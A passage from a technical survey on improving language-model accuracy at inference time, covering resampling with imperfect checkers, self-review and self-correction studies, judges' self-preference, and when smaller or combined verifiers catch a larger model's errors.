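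With one sample, the checker lowers the success rate from 30% to 27%, because it rejects some correct answers and there is no second try. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where filtering a single attempt through a language-model checker reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. In the worked example, the checker also cuts the share of wrong submissions from 70% to 14%, so whether it is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

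The ceiling can also be written as

a/s = 1 / (1 + (f/t) × (1 − p)/p)

so the checker affects it only through the ratio f/t. Raising t from 0.9 to 1 in the example lifts the ceiling from 66% to 68%, while halving f from 0.2 to 0.1 lifts it to 79%. For a system that can afford many samples, a stricter checker is therefore usually better, even if it rejects more good answers. If f is zero, as with a program that accepts only valid mathematical proofs, the ceiling is 100% and false alarms merely make the search longer.

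### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models of different strengths write short programs for two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and used the benchmarks' limited tests as the checker. They then ran a much larger set of tests on the programs that passed to see which were correct.

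Weaker generators had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For some models, even unlimited resampling could not have matched the accuracy of a single program from GPT-4o. The wrong programs that passed typically mishandled unusual inputs or contained logical mistakes that the short tests didn't trigger. They also tended to be less readable than the correct ones.

The formula suggests why weak generators do badly here. When p is lower, there are more wrong programs for each correct one, so a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong, even if the false accept rate is the same.

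Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is 1 − a/s. Iyengar uses it for f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and finds that f is higher for stronger generators. HumanEval's basic tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible. If the tests accept every correct program, a strong model that is right 90% of the time and has 31% of its wrong programs pass will have about 97% of its passing programs correct. For a weak model that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 88%.

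### Why uneven difficulty limits the gain

The calculations so far treat every problem as equally hard. Iyengar analysed 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH collection. The model solved them 27% of the time on average. If it had a 27% chance of solving each problem, ten tries would give coverage of 96% (1 − 0.73¹⁰). With each problem's measured solve rate, coverage at ten tries is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

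Suppose the model solves half of the problems 50% of the time and the other half 4% of the time. The average is still 27%, but ten tries now give a coverage of 67%. Each failure makes it more likely that the problem is a hard one, so after five failures, the chance that the sixth try succeeds has dropped from 27% to about 6%.

Solve rates on real problems vary more smoothly, and many benchmarks have a long tail of very hard problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the density of problems with a small solve rate p is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹, then the share still unsolved after k tries falls in proportion to k⁻ᵅ for large k. The exponent α is commonly below 1. If it is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many tries, whereas it would take only two or three additional tries if every problem had a solve rate of 27%.

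Drawing many answers can therefore produce high coverage without much improving the selected answers. On the MATH problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98%, while majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 10,000 tries will almost certainly include a correct answer, but a majority vote will almost never choose it.

Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because the two models tend to fail on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on these problems have a correlation of 0.80. Mixing their answers would add about five points if their failures were independent, but the measured gain was 1.6 points.

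Uneven difficulty also lowers the precision ceiling. With the checker from the earlier example (t = 0.9, f = 0.2), the ceiling is 82% for the easier half of the problems and 16% for the harder half, for an average of 49%. It would be 62% if all the problems had a solve rate of 27%. With one try per problem, about 62% of the accepted answers are correct, because most of them are answers to easy problems. As sampling continues, the checker eventually accepts an answer to nearly every hard problem too, usually a wrong one, so the share of accepted answers that are correct falls towards 49%.

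As a result, a limited number of tries can be best even with unlimited computation. Suppose a correct submission earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and submitting nothing scores 0. If all problems were equally hard, the share of accepted answers that are correct would stay the same however many were drawn, so it would be best either to draw as many answers as possible or to draw none. With the two groups, the average score is 0.10 for one try, 0.12 for two and 0.10 for three, and it eventually falls below zero as tries increase.

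Stroebl and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on HumanEval with 200 programs per task. The tasks were mostly either easy or hard, and wrong programs were more likely to pass on the hard ones. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they show. At high enough penalties it was zero. When penalties were low, some models benefited from many more tries, and the researchers could not explain why the models differed. The models are old and people wrote the tests, so the exact numbers won't carry over to current systems, but the limit applies to any checker that accepts some wrong answers.

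When there is no usable checker, extra computation can go into training instead of more draws. Yoshiyama and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write practice problems related to one hard programming problem, along with reference solutions, and trained it on them before it tried the original. The share of correct submissions rose by 35 percentage points without a checker for the original problem. This method changes the model's weights for each problem, so it is much more involved than resampling, and it didn't help with problems that the model had almost never solved before.

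### Accepting any passing answer or taking the top-scored one

Many checkers give a score, so a system can submit the answer with the highest score instead of any answer above a threshold. The accuracy ceiling then depends only on the answers at the top of the scale. If a generator is right 30% of the time, and the checker gives its highest score to 10% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, the system's accuracy approaches 0.03/(0.03 + 0.007), or 81%, with enough samples. Accepting any passing answer gave 66% in the earlier example. If 3% of wrong answers also get the highest score, the ceiling drops to 59%.

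A checker can therefore be good on average but bad at choosing the best answer. Iyengar compared submitting the top-scored answer with accepting answers on AI judges' verdicts, using answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The score combined the outputs of many AI judges and reward models (models trained to rate answers). On MATH-500, the top-scored answer was correct 86% of the time with four samples and 93% with 64, while accepting answers on the judges' verdicts gave about 81%. On GPQA's science questions, the top-scored answer was correct only about 43% of the time, while using a single judge's verdict gave 46% to 49%. On SWE-bench Verified, with a different checker, taking the top-scored attempt beat every fixed threshold once there were at least two attempts.

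When the score used to choose an answer is only weakly related to correctness, drawing more answers can make the choice worse, because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong answer with an unusually high score. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) reports this for one such score, based on the spread of a model's internal activations. As the number of samples grew, selection by this score got worse while majority voting improved.

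The same work argues that confidence scores are more useful as weights in a vote, where one extreme value can't decide the result alone. Althoubi found little benefit from this either. Across 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, weighted voting was never significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons. The two methods chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56% of cases.

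## Can a model review and correct its own answer?

Instead of drawing more answers, a system can have the generator work on the answer it already has. Self-review usually runs as a loop:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It receives the request and the draft, and writes a criticism.
3. It receives all of this and writes a revision, which can serve as the draft for another round.

The loop requires two separate abilities, finding errors and repairing them. Suppose the draft wrongly puts the water utility's repair costs at $6.3 million. The model has to identify that error without objecting to the correct leak rate of 14%, and then supply the right figure for the repair costs. Models are often much better at repairing errors than at finding them.

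### How a review can lower accuracy

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compares the first and revised answers of 29 models with public weights. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 2,762 | 159 | 2,921 |
| Wrong before review | 122 | 227 | 349 |
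| Total | 2,884 | 386 | 3,270 |

The review repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159, so accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2%. It repaired 35% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of the right ones, but there were over eight times as many right answers to spoil. If A is the accuracy before the review, R the share of wrong answers it repairs and H the share of right answers it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH

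A review therefore helps only if R/H is greater than A/(1 − A). For Llama-3.1-70B, R had to be more than 8.4 times H, but it was 6.4 times H. For a model that is right 97% of the time, R would have to be more than 32 times H.

Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. It made 19% of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy still rose from 17% to 43% because so few of its first answers were right. The initial 17% is oddly low, as this model solves most such problems when it writes out its working. The second pass may simply have made up for a poor first prompt.

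Across the whole study, review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. The wording of the review prompt also matters. Zhang tried five prompts with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, while prompts that pushed the model to change its answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

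Zhang also trained small classifiers to predict from the first answer whether a review would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only the answers the classifier picked raised it to 86.0%. But for a Qwen3 coding model on causal inference, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was tested on fresh data.

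### Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early version of the loop. One model drafted, criticized and revised its own answer for up to four rounds, with examples of specific criticism to imitate. The loop worked well where quality is a matter of preference. For example, judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its one-step replies in about 75% of comparisons.

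Self-review barely helped in mathematics because the model rarely found its own errors. It raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT got about a quarter of the problems wrong, but its feedback in 94% of cases was that everything looked good. The gain rose to more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced open-ended criticism with factual questions:

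1. The model drafts an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York that wrongly includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes questions that test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers these questions, ideally in a new prompt that leaves out the draft.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and rewrites the list. Clinton was born in Chicago, so her name comes off.

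A model can catch an error it has just made without learning anything new. One reason is that models tend to repeat what is in their input, so leaving the draft out of the checking prompt removes the wrong claim they might copy. The checking question is also easier, because the model only has to recall where one person was born, whereas when asked for a list it can add any name that seems to fit.

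Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on lists written by Llama 65B, an early open model. Without verification, 17% of the names were correct. This rose to 29% when the model could see its draft while answering the verification questions, and to 36% when it could not. Giving each question its own prompt lowered the figure to 32%, though with only 56 lists the difference may be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from deleting names. In the version that reached 36%, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

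The answers in step 3 still come from the model's memory, so the model can confirm an error it makes consistently. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives this as a reason to add retrieved documents to the method, especially in technical fields where details change often.

### The dispute over self-correction

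Several early studies reported large gains from self-review in reasoning tasks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these gains depended on information a real system wouldn't have. In those cases, the earlier researchers had compared each answer with the known correct one and stopped the review loop as soon as they matched, so a review could never spoil a right answer and H was zero.

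Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds, with and without this help. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Review stopped by the correct answer | Review without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
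| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Even GPT-3.5's 14-point gain on CommonSenseQA is weak evidence that it can correct errors. Each question has five options, so a program that ruled out each rejected option and guessed among the rest would fix half of the errors in two tries, raising accuracy to about 88%. GPT-4's small loss on CommonSenseQA could be chance, because each GPT-4 test used only 200 questions.

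"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" found that in one of the Self-Refine tests, which asked for a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, the review prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8% in one try, and reviewing the result lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Does it matter who wrote the text?

A model may overlook errors because they are in its own text. In *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the same error appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. Tsui measured the gap as

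blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in user messages would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own response.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. At least half of the examples in the ordinary fine-tuning sets Tsui examined contained no word that typically introduces a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Such words were common in data written by reasoning models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%.

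These errors were planted, though. When models had made and missed the errors themselves, moving the text to the user's message, so that the user appeared to have written it, let them catch only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors.

Starting a new session for the review has a similar purpose. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new session had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for one review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review there. Only the difference from the second review was statistically clear. Every method found less than 30% of the errors. The study was also small, and Song excluded one run because its records could not be verified.

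Models may also prefer their own text when they act as judges, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that this extends to text from related models. But a judge that can't solve a problem may choose a bad answer because it is uncertain, regardless of who wrote it. To separate the two causes, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after this swap, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. Some judges still showed a real bias toward their own answers. On one set of general requests, Gemma-2-9B was 23 points more likely to vote for an inferior answer when it had written that answer itself.

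A model's review of a text can depend more on the text's label than on its origin. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored sets of story requirements, which carry no recognisable writing style. The models did not favour their own sets when they weren't told who had chosen each one. They gave a set a higher score when it was labelled as their own and a lower score when it was labelled as another's, even when the label was false. Hiding the author from the reviewer is therefore an easy precaution.

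### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models already do some self-review before they answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how much this helps in eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems. They located each point where the reasoning reached a possible answer and counted everything after the first such point as reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

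Examples of reflection are still useful for training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning cut off at different points, from its first possible answer to its sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the longest versions raised accuracy four points over training on the shortest, but nearly all of that gain came from getting the first answer right more often, and the models became hardly any better at correcting themselves.

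Training a model to correct itself more often can also make its final answers less accurate. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods with high rates of self-correction had lower final accuracy than methods that corrected more selectively.

Newer models do benefit from a separate review when a task offers something definite to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for a set of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. Checking a solution only requires putting the values into the formula. Review raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

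Answers to expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam can't be checked so easily. On these questions, review changed 10.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about one point. Stav and colleagues compared review only with a single unreviewed answer, so their results don't show whether review is a better use of computation than voting.

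The latest models can also fail to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collected 248 decisions from research projects in which a senior researcher had corrected an AI agent's plan. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, had to choose between the agent's plan and the corrected one, then reconsider twice. In the first review, the models changed 422 choices from wrong to right and did the reverse for 302. In the second, the counts were 264 and 305. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.3% after the second.

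By these figures, the first review reversed about 28% of the wrong choices and 31% of the right ones. Accuracy rose only because most of the initial choices were wrong. Sun and colleagues selected decisions on which models' responses varied, so the models' judgement is probably better on ordinary questions.

### Review compared with voting

A review takes at least one extra model call, and often two, and those calls could be used to generate more samples instead. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per problem on GSM8K, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and majority voting reached 88.2%.

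*Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (March 2026) supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. Voting over six samples raised accuracy from 56.2% to 64.9%, while self-review raised it from 47.2% to 50.6%. The abstract lists the gain from voting as 9 to 15 points, more than the 8.7 points these figures show. The tests used a smaller model without reasoning training, but the report doesn't give the model's name, its size or the number of test questions. The two methods also started from different accuracies and used different amounts of computation, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

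### Review with outside evidence

Outside evidence helps most with finding errors. A model reviewing "$6.3 million" from memory has little to check the figure against, but with page 31 of the utility's review attached, it can compare the two numbers. Madaan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both saw gains when someone told the model which answers were wrong. Those gains are a rough guide to what reliable evidence could add.

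The evidence used in a review has to be independent of the original mistake. The five models tested by Sun and colleagues averaged 39.2% accuracy on their first choices when given the full project records, compared with 55.8% when given only the two plans. The records contained data and code, but also the agent's mistaken explanations. In one project, a small model had scored zero on some programming tasks because of a faulty scoring program. The agent wrongly wrote in its notes that earlier checks had ruled this out, and Claude Opus 5 accepted the claim without checking it against the code.

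### Proposing an error, then validating it

Without outside evidence, a system can still make errors easier to find by splitting the search into two jobs. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, did this for mathematical proofs. Other models or people had written the proofs, so this is not strictly self-review, but one model can do both jobs:

1. The model splits the solution into halves and quarters, where it is long enough.
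2. For the whole solution and for each part, it proposes possible errors. It always has the full solution in view.
3. In separate calls, a validator receives one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It judges each proposed error 16 times.
4. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any proposed error receives. The system rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

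Judging a specific proposed error is easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging proposed errors. But each proposed error is another chance to reject a good proof, so the validator has to be strict about which errors it accepts.

The system should reject as many bad solutions as it can while rejecting no more than a fixed share of good ones. This goal is "one-sided" because good solutions to hard problems are rare and losing one is a serious setback. The table shows the false accept rates when the system rejects at most 5% of good solutions. "Voting" means the same model judged each whole solution 16 times.

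| Test set | Voting | Proposing and validating | With a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard2Verify (competition-level) | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research-level) | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

On average, splitting the jobs cut the number of bad solutions that an expert would have to read by 46%, and training the validator raised the reduction to 57%. The method needs many more calls, but on the research-level problems it also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds for both voting and their own method using the test solutions, so the share of good proofs rejected could exceed 5% on new problems.

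They then used stronger models to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. The system found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, but the main conclusions held after correction. It also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the error.

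## When can a smaller checker catch a larger model's errors?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. If the gap is wide enough, a small model can check work that it could not have done.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that checking can be easier than producing for different reasons in different kinds of work. Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, which is why multiple-choice tests are easier than open questions. Some computations are slow to carry out, but their results are quick to test. And people can recognise great prose without being able to write it.

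To catch a larger model's errors, a smaller checker needs either evidence in its input or enough knowledge and skill of its own to judge the answer. Its mistakes must also differ from the larger model's, because a checker that makes the same mistake will accept the wrong answer.

### Checking from evidence and from memory

Small trained checkers do fairly well when they have the source document. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests models without it, using 2,526 bibliography entries, some real and some with a known defect, such as an invented title or another paper's author list. The models saw only the entry and had to judge from memory whether the cited work existed as described. The table covers 606 bad entries and 513 good ones.

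| Checker | Bad citations caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97.5% | 94.0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% | 94.7% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.6% | 44.4% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 88% |
| Rule-based database lookup | 82.0% | 5.1% | 88% |
| Lookup, then Sonnet 4.6 with lookup tools for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 98% |

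The Qwen3 models flagged nearly every citation, usually with a stated confidence of 95%. Using a model with eight times as many parameters did not help. If 2% of the citations in real papers were bad, only about 2% of Qwen3-4B's flags would be correct, no better than picking citations at random.

The lookup program contains no language model, but it matched Sonnet because it could consult bibliographic databases. Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results, and those of the combined system, as an upper bound. Rewording the prompt changed the false alarm rates of the four models they tested by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

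A checker with access to evidence can still misuse it. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five database searches per entry, it caught 96.7% of the bad citations, up from 83.7% without searches, but its false alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. It tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match, even though every database lacks some real papers.

A checker can also benefit from having a narrower task, even if it is the same model as the generator. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons. Comparing multiple attempts shows where they disagree, so the checker can investigate a specific discrepancy. Because the work is already finished, the checker can concentrate on testing one claim, and a targeted search or recalculation may find evidence that every attempt missed. Written procedures based on past failures can also direct it to requirements that all the attempts overlooked.

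### When recognising a fact is easier than recalling it

To find out how the gap arises, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact, then asked the models either to supply the answer or to judge a proposed one. The models learned to judge answers before they could supply them. Further training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to supply answers much more than their ability to judge them.

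After training on a replacement answer to update a fact, the models gave the new answer to an open question, but accepted both the new answer and the old one when asked to check. A model that learned of a new director at the water utility might still accept a claim that the previous director is in charge. The new training text did not include a statement that the old answer had become false, and most real updates don't either.

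Commercial models show a similar gap for facts that appear only moderately often in public text. When asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of the correct scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones. Given two different scores for a game, one of them correct, the model will accept only the correct score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it will accept both or neither.

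The models could not reliably recall or check very obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers, but could do both for well-covered facts, such as recent stock index prices. Checking from memory is therefore most useful for facts between these extremes. A small checker is at a disadvantage here because it stores fewer facts, so it probably cannot recognise many of the facts that a large model can recognise but not recall.

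Davidson and colleagues found that smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 had wider gaps between recall and recognition and were worse at checking overall. Their ability to reject incorrect statements declined more than their ability to accept correct ones. The Qwen3 models showed the opposite pattern with citations. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since the citation prompt listed 14 kinds of fabrication to look for. A small model that lacks the relevant knowledge may lean towards "yes" or "no" depending on how the question is worded.

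### Problems the checker has to work through

A mathematics problem can contain everything needed to check a solution, but the checker still has to follow the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, each as both generator and checker, on 12 benchmarks covering 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. The checkers received no supporting documents, though some reasoning questions included a short passage. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the checkers judged a sample of up to eight of these answers, half of them correct where possible.

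Errors from stronger generators were much harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the stronger generator's errors did not come from a harder set of problems.

To explain the difference, the researchers had an AI judge classify almost 99,000 wrong answers. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, made simple arithmetic mistakes or never reached a final answer. A checker can notice these faults without solving the problem. Strong generators made fewer of them. In the cases the researchers examined, a strong model might overlook one possibility early on and then reason consistently from there, so a checker would have to notice the missing possibility to find the error.

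Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 32% of the wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did when checking Llama-3.1-8B, then 92% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 83% of the wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did when checking Qwen3-32B, then 82% of the accepted answers are right, barely more than the 80% without checking.

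Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as checkers on mathematics. GPT-4o had a clear advantage only on problems of medium difficulty and with weaker generators. With strong generators, the gains from the two checkers were similar because both were small, at most about ten percentage points. The gains were also similar on very easy problems, where there was little to improve, and on very hard ones, where neither checker could judge reliably.

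Checkers also rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so their own mistakes caused false alarms. In 39% of GPT-4o's false alarms on hard problems, its reasoning contained such a mistake.

A large checker can be more useful with a small generator than with a large one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. All three models are well behind current ones, so these figures are out of date. The pattern also held for two Qwen3 checkers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict, although they were better at finding errors on easier problems.

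Some of the effect can come from a badly set threshold. Iyengar examined 19 reward models, which give each answer a score. With a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from Llama-3.1-8B. When Iyengar reset the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed more wrong answers from the larger model. The larger model's answers had generally received higher scores. A system that uses such a checker should therefore measure the checker again whenever the generator changes.

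Small checkers look better in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), which used competition proofs that human experts had graded. With ordinary prompts, Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy of 76.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 87.7%. The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the larger ones did, but their rate of accepting incorrect proofs was 13 percentage points higher on average.

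Naik and colleagues examined proofs that the checker had wrongly accepted and found two common failures. Sometimes the checker repeated the flawed argument and approved it. At other times it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument and then accepted the proof as complete. One of their new prompts makes use of the second failure by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is more than trivial.

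They checked each proof with 12 calls, five using a general prompt and one using each of seven specialised prompts, and accepted the proof if at least eight calls approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one test set from 75.5% to 85.2%, above that of the larger models. Evidently, a single general prompt had not drawn out all of the small model's ability. But a model with 35 billion parameters is small only relative to the larger ones, and making 12 calls uses up much of the saving from choosing a smaller model.

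### Checkers that resemble the generator

A checker of any size is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the generator. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured a checker's value as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy without a checker. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family (one from another developer or with different training). Gains were smaller when the two models' answers were more similar. Checking helped more on mathematics and logic than on factual questions.

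Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other model families. The gains from self-checking may be small partly because strong reasoning models already check their work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

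*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolates this effect in questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same set of wrong answers, which came from all six, without knowing which model had written each one. The models were consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, even after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were. A model that misreads a scan when answering will probably misread it again when checking, so this result need not reflect favouritism.

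A checker from another company may still make the same errors as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer, especially when both models were accurate. In one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. The only safe way to find out whether a checker's errors are independent of a generator's is to test the checker on that generator's errors.

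### Combining weak checkers

If single checkers are unreliable, a system can combine several. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, which does this to choose among many answers to one question. The paper uses "generation–verification gap" differently, to mean coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answers. A gap of 20 points means that for 20% of the questions, the model produced a correct answer but the system chose a wrong one.

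They had up to 33 AI judges and reward models, whose accuracy varied widely. A plain average gives a poor checker as much influence as a good one. Weights learned from a large set of labelled answers were up to 11.2 points more accurate, but few users have such a set. Weaver estimates the weights mostly without labels:

1. It converts every checker's scores to yes-or-no votes and discards checkers of very low quality.
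2. It uses a few labelled questions, about 1% of the total, to estimate how often the generator is right.
3. It estimates each checker's accuracy from how often the checkers agree with one another.
4. It calculates the probability that each answer is correct given all the votes, and submits the answer with the highest probability.

Step 3 works because two checkers whose errors are unrelated agree more often the more accurate they are. Suppose half of the answers are correct and each checker is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones. If A and B agree on 74% of the answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. For example, A and B are both right 72% of the time and both wrong 2% of the time, so they agree 74% of the time.

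The calculation assumes that the checkers' votes are independent given whether the answer is correct. If B and C miss the same kinds of errors, they will agree more often than this assumption predicts, and the method will overestimate their accuracy and give them too much weight.

Weaver used checkers of up to 72 billion parameters to select from answers generated by Llama 3.3 70B. The selected answers were correct 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a 400-million-parameter encoder to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. The encoder kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced the computation needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

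That is a strong result for small checkers, but less dramatic than 98.7% makes it seem, because submitting the generator's first answer unchecked would keep about 83% of Weaver's accuracy. Weaver gained about 14.5 points over that baseline. The encoder also learned from the larger checkers' scores, so it will tend to repeat their mistakes. Those mistakes can be serious, since Weaver's combined score did worse than a single judge on GPQA's science questions in Iyengar's tests.

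### When more votes stop helping

A simpler combination is to ask several AI judges and accept an answer if most of them do. Voting makes the judges' more likely verdict even more likely, whether or not it is correct. If each judge has a 30% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine independent judges accepts it about 10% of the time, but if each has a 70% chance, the majority accepts it about 90% of the time.

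Iyengar derives the exact condition under which extra votes do harm. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false accept rates with one vote, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates with a majority of k votes. For a generator that is right with probability p, the precision ceiling with k votes is

pTₖ / (pTₖ + (1 − p)Fₖ)

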